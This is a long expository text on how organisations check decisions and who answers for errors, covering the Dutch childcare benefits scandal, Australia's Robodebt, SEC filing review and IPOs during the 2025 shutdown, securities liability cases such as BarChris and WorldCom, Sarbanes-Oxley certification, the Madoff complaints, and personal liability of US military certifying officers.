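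From 2013 the office used a risk-scoring model to choose claims for closer checking. The model learned from past claims that staff had marked as correct or incorrect, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that the officials who checked high-scoring claims were not told why those claims had scored high. Like American audit scores without random audits, such a model repeats its users' past habits, so if staff have checked foreigners more closely in the past, it will send them more foreigners to check. In December 2021 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, including in this model.

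The tax authority used the model to choose whom to check, but the model did not set the penalty, and many families came under suspicion in other ways. After a scandal in 2013 over Bulgarian gangs who claimed Dutch benefits, the authority set up teams to look for organised fraud. These teams investigated entire childminding agencies and stopped payments to an agency's clients before establishing whether each family had done anything wrong. In 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 parents who had used one agency.

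Dutch officials had a stronger defence than Australian officials. They said the law required them to reclaim everything, and the Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, agreed with them for years. In October 2019 the court reversed its position, although Parliament had not changed the relevant law, and held that the office could reduce a benefit in proportion to what the parent had failed to pay. Australian appellants had won under the existing rule, but Dutch parents mostly lost because the court read the law as harshly as the office did.

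In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the benefits office, wrote in a memo that the office had treated the parents at one agency wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice. A parliamentary committee investigated in 2020. In its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, the committee blamed ministers and officials, the courts for upholding the rule, and parliament itself for passing such a strict law.

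Prime Minister Mark Rutte and his government resigned over the affair on 15 January 2021. An election was already due two months later, and Rutte stayed on as caretaker and then returned as prime minister. Prosecutors had decided earlier that month not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The resignation was the kind of accountability Mark Bovens describes, in which the people at the top answer for the whole organisation. It did not establish which officials were at fault.

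The government offered each affected parent at least €30,000. Nearly 70,000 people applied before the deadline at the end of 2023, and by 2025 the authorities had recognised roughly 40,000 of them as victims. Many of those with larger losses were still waiting for a full assessment. The office that had demanded money quickly and in bulk was slow to repay it because caseworkers had to reconstruct each family's history from old files.

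### Checking the rule as well as the cases

Correlated error is the same mistake repeated across many cases because one rule or model decided them all. A program that averages everyone's pay, for example, makes the same mistake for every recipient with the same working pattern. A hundred officers assessing debts by hand would make different mistakes, and some would notice that a waitress's payslips stop in December.

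Correlated error does great harm, but a small random sample can reveal it. Suppose half of all averaged debts were wrong. A random check of ten would have a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.5^10) of including at least one wrong debt. A hundred checks would have equalled 0.5% of the reviews the department's staff used to do each year. The department ran trials in 2015 but, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, never properly evaluated them before the national launch.

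The checker would have needed evidence from outside the program, such as payslips or the employer's payment dates. Someone who repeated the program's calculation would have got the same answer and reported an error rate of zero. The Ombudsman's review had this weakness because he examined the program's business rules and concluded they matched the law.

Payslips would not have helped in the Netherlands, where an auditor rechecking the mother's claim would have found that she really was €300 short and that the office had applied its rule correctly. The auditor would have had to ask whether a €300 shortfall should cost her €10,000, a question most audits leave to somebody else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that Australia let independent experts inspect the rules behind automated decisions, and consider giving a public body the power to audit those decisions for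 fairness as well as technical accuracy. It also wanted departments to identify tribunal rulings with wider implications and report them to senior officials, so that one person's successful appeal could lead someone to reconsider the rule.

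## Company filings: selective review and liability for the filer

Robodebt left benefit recipients to check the government's calculations, often without the payslips they needed. American securities law also leaves most of the checking to people outside the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but these people have access to the records. A company that sells shares to the public must describe its business, finances and risks truthfully, and the SEC reads only part of what companies file. If the description is false, investors can claim their losses from the company, and often from its directors, its auditors and the banks that sold the shares.

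### What the SEC reads

Until 2002, no law set how often the SEC had to review a company's reports. When the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after years of false accounting, the last annual report SEC staff had reviewed was the one for 1997. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following year. Section 408 requires the SEC to review, at least once every three years, every company that regularly files financial reports. Lynn recalls in *More SOX* (2022) that the new duty greatly enlarged the agency's Division of Corporation Finance and shifted its focus to accounting.

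Sarbanes-Oxley also lists reasons for the SEC to review a company's filings more often. The company may have corrected its past results, have a more volatile share price than other companies, or be one of the largest on the market. It may be a young company whose share price is unusual relative to its earnings, or its business may affect a whole sector of the economy. The SEC may also consider any other factor it finds relevant.

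In fiscal 2023 and 2024 the division completed 6,695 reviews of annual reports, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General. That is about 3,350 a year, more than the roughly 2,470 needed to review each of some 7,400 companies once every three years. Staff first screen filings for a particular deal, such as a share sale or a merger. In the same two years they screened 9,531 of these filings and reviewed 3,352, or 35%.

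The SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019) describes three kinds of review, in which staff examine the whole filing, only the accounts and management's explanation of them, or only a few specific items. For annual reports, staff usually do the second kind. Two of the nine industry offices, those for energy and transport and for life sciences, completed no full reviews of annual reports in the two years.

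If something looks wrong or unclear, the staff send a comment letter, though many reviews end without one. Suppose a furniture chain reports that profits rose 20% "excluding unusual items", and the unusual items are shop closures that happen every year. An examiner may ask why the chain considers them unusual. The chain can correct the report, defend the figure, or promise to present it differently next year, and the letters continue until the staff are satisfied. The SEC later publishes both sides of the correspondence.

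Like the IRS with its audit formulas, the SEC keeps its detailed selection criteria secret, but the three-year rule is still somewhat predictable. The division interprets it as one review in any three consecutive fiscal years, so a company reviewed in October 2022 could go almost four years, until September 2026, before its next review. The extra reviews stop companies from counting on such a long gap.

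### Choices without recorded reasons

The inspector general's August 2025 audit found that the division selected filings by risk and had met the three-year duty. But staff often had not recorded why they chose a company for an extra review, and only one of the nine industry offices recorded its reasons consistently. The division's guidance on the six factors had been a draft since May 2017 and covered only one of them, the company's size. It did not specify, for example, how far a share price must swing to count as volatile.

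The auditors also tested 43 reviews of annual reports and found that staff had recorded what they planned to cover in only about 40% of them. The auditors chose the 43 by judgement, so the share across all reviews could be quite different. A contractor's evaluation had found similar inconsistencies in 2022.

If a fraud comes to light at a company that the staff passed over, the division can show that it obeyed the three-year rule, but it may not be able to explain why it spent the time on another company instead. Division leaders told the auditors that the managers who make these choices have long experience. That may well be true, but when those managers leave, the division loses whatever they haven't written down. More than a third of the programme's staff were eligible to retire in February 2025, and by August, 27 of 299 had left or agreed to leave.

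The division accepted all three of the audit's recommendations and promised to start recording its reasons. In a letter quoted in Ho's *SEC IG Urges Better Guidance, Documentation for Selecting Company Filings for Review*, it denied that the findings showed "any material issues with the overall effectiveness" of its controls. The audit cannot settle whether the controls are effective, because the auditors checked whether staff had followed procedures and did not reread the filings to count missed errors. The SEC describes no counterpart to the IRS's random audits or the patent office's quality reviews, so nobody can say how many misleading reports go undetected, whether or not they were reviewed.

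The contractor had also recommended using machine learning to assign and screen filings. When the inspector general asked staff whether any of the process could be automated, 24 of 109 said yes. Yet 49 of the 91 who explained their answers gave examples of tasks a computer could do, such as gathering financial ratios, though they wanted to leave professional judgement to people.

### Going public while the SEC was closed

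Before an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, a company files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under section 8(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, the statement normally takes effect on the twentieth day after filing, even if nobody at the SEC has read it.

Companies rarely let a registration statement take effect automatically after 20 days. They usually add a delaying amendment, a paragraph that postpones the effective date until the SEC declares the statement effective. Without it, every change to the statement restarts the 20 days, which makes it awkward to set a price at the last minute. The SEC can also issue a stop order against a statement it considers misleading.

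The largest companies, those with at least $700 million of shares held by investors, can generally file a registration statement that takes effect immediately, without prior review, according to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes Significant Changes to the Registered Offering Framework* (2026). Lynn credits section 408 with making this possible, because the SEC was by then reading the same companies' annual reports more often. In May 2026, the SEC proposed extending this option to many smaller listed companies after 12 months of regular reporting, as Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Reforms to Capital Markets Framework* explains.

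When a registration statement takes effect, that does not mean the SEC has found it true or "passed upon the merits" of the shares, under Section 23 of the same Act (printed in the U.S. Code as *Unlawful representations*). Telling a buyer otherwise is illegal, so neither investors' advisers nor company salesmen may invoke the SEC's authority for a check it may not have made. In patent law, by contrast, courts defer to the examiner.

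The federal government shut down for 43 days from 1 October 2025, and the SEC furloughed its reviewers. Companies filed more than 900 registration statements in that time, according to Goodwin's *Division of Corporation Finance Guidance on Operations After the Government Shutdown* (2025). Most could wait for the staff to return, but some removed their delaying amendments so that their statements would take effect automatically after 20 days.

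MapLight Therapeutics, a developer of drugs for brain disorders, was the first operating company to complete an IPO this way during a shutdown. Its registration statement took effect on 25 October and its shares began trading two days later, according to *Your Post-Shutdown IPO Roadmap* (Dunshee, 2025), a blog post from Cooley, the law firm that advised MapLight. The company raised $258.9 million from the IPO and a simultaneous private sale of shares. Navan, a business travel software company, followed on 30 October and raised $923 million. Two more Cooley clients priced their IPOs in the first week of November, while the SEC was still closed.

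By 20 October seven companies, including the electric aircraft maker Beta Technologies, had chosen the 20-day route, according to Bloomberg Law's *Shutdown Stalemate Brings US IPO Holdouts Off the Sidelines* (2025). IFR's *US ECM Calendar* noted that the insurance technology company Exzeo also planned its sale around automatic effectiveness.

These companies had already had some contact with the SEC. MapLight had made its filing public on 19 September, before the shutdown, and Ervine (2025), in *IPO Prices After Registration Statement Effective Under 8(a)*, inferred that the staff probably had few comments left. The stock exchanges also did some of the SEC's screening. Nasdaq said it generally would not list a company unless it had substantially finished answering the SEC's comments before the shutdown. In borderline cases, it would consider whether the company's lawyers and auditors were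 willing to vouch that all the comments had been dealt with. The New York Stock Exchange had published a similar policy during the previous shutdown. We can therefore infer little from the autumn of 2025 about how honest companies would be if nobody had read anything they filed.

The SEC reminded companies that the usual liability applied whether or not its staff had finished reviewing a filing. MapLight warned investors in its prospectus that it might have to correct the document after the sale, or face a stop order and lawsuits.

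In December, Navan reported that quarterly spending on sales and marketing had risen 39%, to nearly $95 million, and that its finance chief was leaving. The shares, sold at $25 in the offering, closed the next day at $12.90 and later fell as low as $9.20, according to *Navan Inc*, a page by the plaintiffs' law firm Glancy. Another firm, Kahn Swick & Foti (2026), filed a class action against those the law expects to answer for a registration statement: the company, the executives and directors who signed it, and the underwriters, the banks that sold the shares. A falling share price does not prove that the statement was false, and investors often sue companies whose filings the SEC has reviewed.

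### Who pays for a false statement

Section 11 of the Securities Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, is the main source of that liability. It allows buyers to sue if a registration statement contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact, meaning one that would matter to an investor. They can sue the company, everyone who signed the statement, every director, the underwriters, and experts such as auditors for the parts they certified.

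The buyer doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive him, and he usually doesn't have to show that he read the registration statement. If he bought more than a year later, after the company had published a full year's earnings, he has to show that he relied on the statement, but the law lets him do this without having read it.

What a defendant must prove to escape depends on who he is and which part was wrong.

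| Defendant | False statement in a part certified by an expert | False statement elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The company | No defence of having taken care | No defence of having taken care |
| Directors, other signers and underwriters | They did not believe it was false and had no reasonable ground to | They investigated reasonably, and reasonably believed it was true |
| The expert who certified the part | He investigated reasonably, and reasonably believed it was true | Not liable as an expert |

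An investigation is reasonable if it is done with the care that a "prudent man" would take with his own property. The company is strictly liable, like the officials who certify military payments, but it can still argue that the falsehood was immaterial, that the buyer knew about it, or that the buyer sued too late. The buyer must sue within one year of when he discovered the falsehood or should have discovered it, and no more than three years after the offering.

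Damages depend on how much value the shares have lost. An investor who bought at $25 in an IPO and sold at $12.90 before suing can claim up to $12.10 a share. If the defendants prove that $5 of the fall came from a general slump in technology shares, she can recover only $7.10. An underwriter normally cannot owe more than the total price of the shares it sold to the public.

A director who expects problems with the statement can't protect himself by keeping quiet. If he resigns, or takes the legal steps to do so, he must also tell the SEC and the company in writing, before the statement takes effect, that he will not be responsible for it. If it took effect without his knowledge, he must do the same as soon as he finds out and also give public notice.

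### The directors who had not read it

In *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp.* (1968), Edward McLean, a federal judge in New York, considered each defendant's defense in turn. BarChris built bowling alleys, mostly on credit. In May 1961, as the bowling boom was fading, it sold bonds to the public. It filed for bankruptcy in October 1962, and the buyers sued.

BarChris's registration statement listed $6.9 million in unfilled orders, when the true figure was about $2.4 million. It also did not disclose how many customers were behind on their payments, or that the company would use more than $1 million of the money it raised for purposes such as paying old debts.

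The two founders had little formal education, and McLean thought they might never have read or understood the document. They were still liable, because a director's liability for a registration statement does not depend on whether he read it. Another director, a banker, had joined the board only a month before the sale. He had made some general enquiries about BarChris and received favourable answers, but never saw the final version of the statement. McLean held him liable too, because the law has no exception for new directors.

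The underwriters had done more. Their lawyers read some of the company's board minutes and questioned its managers, but they did not insist on getting the missing minutes or examine the important contracts. They took the managers' word for the rest. McLean held that this was not a reasonable investigation, because underwriters who merely pass on what a company tells them give investors no protection.

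The outside directors and underwriters escaped liability for errors in the audited 1960 accounts, which they had no reason to doubt, but the auditors, Peat Marwick, did not. The man in charge of the audit was not yet a certified public accountant and had never led an audit before. He spent about 20 hours checking whether anything important had changed since the accounts closed. He asked the managers questions and accepted their answers without verifying any of them.

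McLean's ruling therefore requires more than reading. The $6.9 million figure was false, and its readers could have learned that only from the contracts.

### When an auditor's word is not enough

Under section 11, a director or underwriter can rely on an auditor without investigating the audited figures. *In re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2004) limited this reliance. WorldCom was a telephone company that collapsed in 2002. It had greatly inflated its reported profits by recording billions of dollars of ordinary costs as investments. These costs were mainly fees for using other companies' lines. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts. Banks had sold about $17 billion of its bonds in 2000 and 2001.

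Judge Denise Cote refused the banks' request to dismiss the claims about the audited accounts before trial. She held that an underwriter may rely on an audit until it meets a red flag, which is anything that would make a prudent person doubt the figures. WorldCom reported line costs that were a markedly smaller share of revenue than those of AT&T and Sprint, its main rivals, and a jury could decide that the banks should have asked why. The banks also could not treat WorldCom's quarterly accounts as an expert's work, because Andersen had not audited them.

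The banks reasonably replied that the figures were public, that professional analysts had seen them, and that a company with low costs might simply be efficient. After a collapse, almost any oddity can look like a warning. Cote ruled that a jury would have to decide whether the banks had been careless, but all the underwriters settled before one did. Together with other defendants, they paid investors more than $6 billion, and a dozen former directors contributed over $20 million of their own money.

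Under the red-flag rule, the banks could rely on the expert for most of WorldCom's accounts and question only the figures that did not fit, which was less work than re-auditing the company. This resembles triage, except that a bank may be liable if it overlooks a figure it should have questioned. The banks also had less and less time to ask questions, because large companies can sell bonds within days under a registration statement that is already in effect.

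### Signing for the whole company

Section 11 applies to registration statements. Investors who sue over false annual or quarterly reports usually have to prove that someone deceived them deliberately or recklessly, and chief executives could say that they had left the accounts to others. Sarbanes-Oxley made that defense harder by requiring their signatures.

Under section 302, the chief executive and the finance chief must each certify every annual and quarterly report. They state that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to bring errors and fraud to their attention, and confirm that they have evaluated these controls. Section 906 requires a second certificate and makes it a crime to certify a report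 knowing that it does not comply. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, or 20 years and $5 million if the executive does so wilfully.

Neither section requires the executive to check every account, and both allow for honest ignorance. But an executive who says that nobody told him about a fraud is also admitting that the controls he vouched for did not work. Dennis Thompson makes a similar argument about officials who should have known, except that the executive has signed a statement about the controls in advance.

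A chief executive with 40 subsidiaries cannot know what is in all their books, so many companies ask lower managers to sign certificates of their own, though Sarbanes-Oxley does not require this. For example, the finance manager of a Belgian subsidiary might certify that he knows of no unrecorded debts. The European controller would rely on his certificate and those of 11 colleagues when she signs hers, and the finance chief in Chicago would rely on hers.

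A company can use the chain of certificates to question people who know the answers. If something goes wrong, the certificates show who vouched for what, which helps with the problem of many hands. But the chain can also give everyone who signs above the lowest level a reason to stop checking. If they stop, the certificate signed in Chicago is no more reliable than the one signed in Belgium, whose signer may fear for his job if he reports a problem. Robodebt's approvals had the same weakness.

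Richard Scrushy was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification. He had founded HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals that overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud and testified against him. His lawyers argued that the finance chiefs had deceived him and were now lying to get shorter sentences. In June 2005 the jury acquitted him on all 36 counts.

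Scrushy's signature proved that he had certified the accounts, but not that he knew they were false. One of the finance chiefs, Weston Smith, had already pleaded guilty to the same offence, so the law could produce a conviction when the signer admitted what he knew. In 2009 an Alabama judge, applying the lower standard of proof in civil cases, found Scrushy responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion to shareholders.

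Another part of Sarbanes-Oxley, section 304, applies regardless of what executives knew. Its penalty is much milder than 20 years in prison but much easier to enforce. If a company has to correct its accounts because of misconduct, the SEC can recover the bonuses and profits from share sales that the chief executive and finance chief received in the year after the false report. The Ninth Circuit held in 2016 that this applies even if someone else committed the misconduct. In 2011 Maynard Jenkins, the former head of the car parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed to return $2.8 million although the SEC never accused him of taking part in the fraud.

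### Did the signatures change anything?

Researchers have found it hard to isolate the effect of certification. In the summer of 2002, the SEC ordered the heads of nearly a thousand of the largest companies to swear to their accounts by a deadline in August. If investors had learned something from the oaths, share prices should have moved. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found no unusual movement, whether or not companies certified on time. In a 2006 study of large bank holding companies, Beverly Hirtle of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that their shares rose slightly when they certified. Banks' accounts are hard for outsiders to judge, which may be why investors learned more from these oaths.

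Share prices reflect what investors believed, and the accounts might have improved without investors noticing. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, looked for signs of manipulation in the accounts. They found that companies increasingly used accounting estimates to flatter their profits until 2002, then did so less. But companies began to make more business decisions aimed at reaching a profit target, such as cutting research spending. An executive can truthfully certify accounts that report such a cut, even if the cut harms the company.

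Certification may explain little of the change. Sarbanes-Oxley also tightened the rules for auditors and board committees, and the Enron and WorldCom scandals had frightened executives.

Deterrence also depends on how often someone follows up a false report, and the SEC now does so less. It brought 16 actions against public companies and their subsidiaries in fiscal 2026, down from 56 the year before and the fewest since records began in fiscal 2010 (Randall, 2026, *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins*). Settlements totalled $184 million, also a record low. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, says the agency no longer judges its enforcement by the number of cases. A larger share of the cases named individuals than in any of the previous ten years, which fits the purpose of personal certification. Still, 16 cases among more than 7,400 companies is about one for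 every 460, so private lawsuits have to provide most of the threat.

### The complaints about Bernard Madoff

Selecting filings by risk means guessing where the problems are, but in the case of Bernard Madoff, outsiders told the SEC where to look. Madoff ran a respected stockbroking firm in New York and an investment business that reported remarkably steady returns. He made no real investments for the investment business's clients and paid them with money from newer clients. When he confessed in December 2008, their statements showed about $65 billion that did not exist.

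The SEC's inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantial complaints about Bernard Madoff since 1992. Several came from Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst whose employer had asked him to copy Madoff's strategy. Markopolos concluded that the strategy could not produce the returns Madoff reported, and first wrote to the SEC in 2000. In 2005 he sent a long memo listing about 30 warning signs. One, which could be checked without inside information, was that the strategy would have needed more options (contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price) than the whole market contained.

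The SEC responded to complaints about Madoff with three examinations and two investigations, but its staff never obtained independent proof that he was buying the shares he claimed to buy. One team focused on whether he was trading ahead of his customers, because it knew that kind of misconduct best. Two offices examined him at the same time and learned about each other only when he told them. Examiners drafted a request to an outside body for his trading records but did not send it because reviewing the data would take too long.

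In 2006 Madoff gave investigators his account number at the central depository that holds shares for American brokers. He later said he had expected them to check it and catch him within days, but they never obtained the records that would have exposed him. On one day in January 2005, he supposedly held about $2.5 billion of large companies' shares for a single group of funds, while his depository account contained less than $18 million.

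The inspector general found no evidence that anyone had bribed or pressured the staff. Many were inexperienced, and some distrusted Markopolos because he was not an insider and seemed to want a reward. When Madoff contradicted himself, they generally asked him to explain and accepted his answer, much as BarChris's auditor had done with the company's managers. Unlike the auditor's firm, neither the staff nor the SEC had to compensate the investors.

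The SEC's examinations may even have helped Madoff. He told prospective clients that the agency had examined his business, and some were reassured that it had found no fraud.

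## Military payments: officials who must repay errors

American certifying officers vouch that government payments are lawful and correct. Unlike the SEC examiners who missed Bernard Madoff's fraud, they must repay improper payments with their own money. The military pays too many bills for these officers to examine each one, but they are still liable for all of them.

### Liable as soon as the money leaves

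Suppose an army base orders 40 office chairs at $200 each. The supplier delivers 30 but bills for 40, and a clerk prepares a voucher, the document that requests payment. A certifying officer signs it, and a disbursing officer, who pays what the certifying officer approves, sends $8,000. The government has overpaid by $2,000, which the certifying officer now owes it.

OpenJurist's *31 USC 3528* makes the certifying official responsible for the facts in the voucher and its supporting records, the arithmetic, and whether the law allows the payment from the fund involved. The official must repay the money if the certificate was inaccurate or misleading, the law prohibited the payment, or the government did not legally owe it.

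The certifying officer is strictly liable, like a company that issues shares. According to GAO's 2006 manual on federal spending law, he is liable from the moment of payment, even if a superior ordered him to approve it. The government may pursue him before it pursues the supplier, though anything it recovers from the supplier usually reduces his debt. He can ask for relief, a later decision that releases him from the debt. The Treasury Department's *Case study 1*, part of its training for certifying officers, stresses that refusing relief does not create the debt, which already exists.

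The rule grew out of a reorganisation in June 1933, when President Franklin Roosevelt moved the job of paying most agencies' bills to the Treasury. The agencies still decided what to buy, so the officials who sent the money no longer knew much about the purchases. In 1941 Congress passed an act making the agencies' certifying officers responsible for the facts and legality of payments. The act also allowed officers to be relieved of repayment, partly because Congress had been passing private laws to excuse individual officers. The military stayed mostly outside this system until 1996, when Congress authorised the Defense Department to appoint its own certifying officers.

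### Two grounds for relief

An officer can get relief if he relied on official records and could not have discovered the truth with reasonable care. In the example, the record might be a warehouse's signed receipt for 40 chairs. He can also get relief for a payment that broke a rule but did the government little harm, if the government took on the obligation in good faith and received something of value, and no law specifically prohibits the payment. For instance, a payment under a maintenance contract that the wrong official extended could qualify if the contractor did the work. On either ground, the officer can lose relief if his agency did not try hard enough to recover the money from the recipient.

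The Defense Department describes the officer's position as a "presumption of negligence". He must prove that he was not negligent and did not cause the loss. In practice, strict liability with relief is therefore close to ordinary liability for carelessness, with the burden of proof reversed. An officer who checked a payment but kept no record of the check may have trouble proving it.

Officers have received conflicting advice about who can protect them. The statute lets the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, grant relief. In 1991 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that this violated the separation of powers, because GAO works for Congress. The Treasury Department's *Job Aid 2* therefore tells officers to seek relief from their own agencies, but GAO continued to decide cases. GAO's manual says that an officer who doubts a payment can protect himself by getting a decision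 from GAO in advance, but that advice from his agency's lawyers does not guarantee protection. According to the Treasury's training, however, a GAO decision would not protect him, but the Justice Department would not sue him if he had followed his general counsel's opinion.

### Relying on a system

GAO (1993) wrote in its policy manual for federal agencies that it is "usually impractical" for officers to examine each transaction personally, and that they must rely on computer systems, controls and other staff. It also warned that certification might become "too routine" as a result. Officers remain liable when the process is automated, but they may be relieved of liability if they had good reason to believe that the controls worked.

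He needs evidence for that belief. GAO looks for written procedures, a sensible division of duties, and reviews thorough and frequent enough to show that the controls are reliable. In a 1996 case about automated payments at the Department of Veterans Affairs, it said these reviews should happen at least once a year. An officer who has never seen one doesn't know whether the system is reliable.

GAO granted relief on this basis to a certifying officer at the National Science Foundation in 1994. Someone had entered the wrong code into the payment system, and the money went to the wrong contractor. The officer could have found the mistake by reading the supporting papers, but GAO held that the volume of payments made reading them every time an undue burden.

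An officer cannot use the same argument if his agency hides the facts from him. In a 1970 case, an agency refused to tell its certifying officer what some confidential expenses were for. GAO held that he would be liable if he certified them anyway, unless a statute specifically allowed secret spending.

### Checking a sample of small bills

Congress also allows agencies to examine a random sample of vouchers before payment instead of all of them, within limits set by GAO. An officer who relies in good faith on an approved sampling plan is not liable for errors in vouchers that were not examined, if his agency tries to recover the money. This protects him more definitely than relief does, because he knows before he signs which checks he has to make.

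GAO's test for whether to sample is a comparison of costs. Let *N* be the number of vouchers, *n* the number checked, *c* the cost of checking one, and *l* the average loss on a voucher that nobody checks. If checking catches every error, sampling saves money when

*n* × *c* + (*N* − *n*) × *l* < *N* × *c*,

which simplifies to *l* < *c*. An agency should check only a sample if the average loss on an unchecked voucher is smaller than the cost of checking it. Suppose a check costs $10. If one small bill in a hundred contains a $500 overpayment, the average loss is $5 and sampling makes sense. If one large bill in a hundred contains a $50,000 overpayment, the average loss is $500 and the agency should check them all.

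GAO's manual therefore allowed sampling only for vouchers of up to $2,500, and told each agency to choose its own limit below that. *Certifying Officers, Departmental Accountable Officials, and Review Officials* (2022), a chapter of the Department of Defense's financial rules, still set the ceiling at $2,500, though inflation had roughly halved the value of that sum since 1993. Under the same chapter, a defence office that wanted a different plan had to apply to the department's own comptroller, not to GAO. The department issued the current edition of the chapter in October 2024.

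### The plan GAO refused

In 2003 the Defense Finance and Accounting Service (DFAS), which pays the military's bills, asked GAO to let it sample contract payments of up to $500,000. Its office in Columbus, Ohio, handled about 78,000 vouchers a month, worth $7.2 billion. A computer system processed about 35,000 of them automatically, and about 120 examiners and supervisors prepared the rest by hand.

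About 55,000 of the vouchers were above $2,500, so the rules required examining each one before payment. A separate DFAS team, equivalent to 6.5 full-time staff, looked for errors but checked only about 1,500 of these vouchers a month. At that rate, checking all 55,000 a second time would have taken nearly 240 full-time staff.

Over ten months the team found errors in 2,019 of the 15,021 vouchers it checked, or 13.4%. The overpayments totaled about $4.8 million, or roughly $320 per voucher checked. If each team member cost $100,000 a year, a check cost about $36. DFAS might therefore have saved money by hiring more checkers, although the team chose its vouchers by judgement, so the others may have contained smaller errors.

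DFAS proposed that the same staff instead check every hand-prepared voucher of $500,000 or more, plus a random sample of everything else, including automatic payments of any size. This would raise the share of the money they examined from 6.5% to more than 53%. DFAS expected to catch more overpayments and save about $4.2 million a year.

GAO's *Payment Processing* (2003) rejected the plan, mainly because the figures did not support the claimed saving. The team had not picked its vouchers at random, so it could not project its results to the rest. DFAS had not explained why the monthly samples ranged from 985 to 1,894 vouchers, and it had counted only the first error on each invoice. It also seemed to have based the $500,000 threshold on how many staff it had rather than on how much error the government could tolerate.

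GAO also distrusted the payment system, which dated from 1968. Corrections to earlier payments made up $49 billion of $198 billion in recent contract payment transactions, and the Defense Department had just abandoned a replacement system after seven years of work. GAO warned that officers who relied on the plan without GAO's approval would risk being held personally liable for vouchers that nobody had examined.

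GAO was right about the statistics, but its refusal left in place a system in which the team reviewed much less of the money. DFAS could have answered the main criticism with a trial. A random sample of 1,000 vouchers, less than a month's work for the team, would have measured an error rate of around 13% to within about two percentage points. Measuring the dollars lost would have required a larger sample, because a few big overpayments can make up most of the total. GAO had not tested the payment system for this decision, and it offered to consider a better plan.

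### When several people handle a payment

The Defense Department's 2022 rules require a certifying officer to take a training course before his appointment and again every year. They also specify in advance who is liable for which payments. If a second officer later changes a voucher, for example to add interest, she is liable only for the payment that results from her change, and the first officer remains liable for the original. An officer who certifies a whole file of payments at once is liable for every voucher in it that nobody has certified individually. The first signer therefore can't assume, as managers in a chain of company certificates might, that a later signature will protect him.

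Officials who supply information, such as a warehouse clerk who confirms a delivery, can also owe money, but only if the department formally appointed them to that role and they were negligent. Officials who review payments are not liable. This makes it easier for them to report errors, because they don't have to repay the ones they missed.

Liability depends on formal appointment, not influence. In GAO's *Veterans Affairs* (2005), a director who had approved an improper payment did not have to repay it because he was not a designated certifying officer. GAO told the department to recover the money from the recipient if possible, or otherwise from the officer who had certified the payment. A senior official can therefore press for a doubtful payment while the officer who certifies it bears the risk of having to repay it.

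### Lunches, coffee cups and a late fee

Jeffrey Elmore certified purchase card bills at a defence logistics centre in Ohio. Government employees use these cards to buy small items, and an officer certifies the monthly bill before the government pays the bank. Auditors found four improper charges, totalling $402.81, on the bills he certified in 2004. GAO refused to relieve him of liability for any of them in *Mr. Jeffrey Elmore* (2007).

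Two of the charges, totalling $360, were for restaurant lunches for 16 contractors and seven employees. Local rules banned using the cards for food. Elmore's centre said that a government lawyer had approved the lunches orally, but the lawyers denied it. Another $22.81 paid for disposable coffee cups for visitors. Auditors had already caught Elmore approving cups in 2001 and 2002, and DFAS had excused him in March 2004, but he approved more that July.

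The last charge was a $20 late fee for a college course. The employee who took the course had retired and left her successor a note saying a fee might appear. The successor accepted the fee, and Elmore certified it without any supporting document. The college later cancelled the fee as a mistake but would not refund it.

Elmore's one good argument was that his agency had instructed officers in his position to "refrain from disputing" improper or questionable charges if the bank was entitled to payment. GAO replied that an agency's rules cannot override the statute, and that a certifying officer must be able to question a payment and refuse it. This is a sensible reading of the law, but it put Elmore at risk for doing what his written instructions appeared to require. The trade site FedSmith (2007) reported that the decision had cost him about $400. *Certifying Officer Legislation Training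 for Purchase Card Payments*, a course that uses the case as an example and calls him "Mr. X", gives the amount as $403.

Elmore could have spotted these charges from the papers in front of him, while the officer at the National Science Foundation would have had to search for a wrong code. The same distinction explains GAO's decision in *U.S. Forest Service* (2004), in which an officer paid a supplier $5,631.85 twice during a forest fire because she certified carbon copies of invoices she had already approved. GAO refused to relieve her of liability despite the emergency.

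### Random punishment or routine forgiveness?

There seems to be no public count of how often certifying officers actually repay errors. Agencies decide many cases internally, and GAO very rarely brings formal charges against an officer's account, according to its manual. The government generally has only three years to act, unless there was fraud. In one of the Treasury's training exercises, an officer approved two illegal staff lunches four and five years ago. She was liable for both, but no longer has to repay them because nobody charged her in time.

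Officials can be held liable for losses too large for them to repay. In 1977 an employee of the Department of Transportation stole more than $850,000 by adding his name to lists of transit agencies due to receive grants. The certifying officer had either missed the name of a private individual among the agencies or failed to check that the amounts added up. GAO told the department to collect from the officer whatever it could not recover from the thief. GAO acknowledges in its manual that nobody "remotely expects" an official to repay several hundred thousand dollars, but argues that repaying even part of it sends a message.

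A duty that nobody can fully perform could end up punishing a few unlucky people or excusing everyone, and there is some evidence of both problems. GAO's manual found no case in which an officer who met either standard for relief was refused it. But that relief was for officers who had taken care, and it was not automatic, since other officers were refused. Luck matters more in the size of the bill. An officer owes what the government lost, however slight his mistake, so the same moment of inattention can cost one person $20 and another $850,000. Luck also affects whether an auditor examines the payment.

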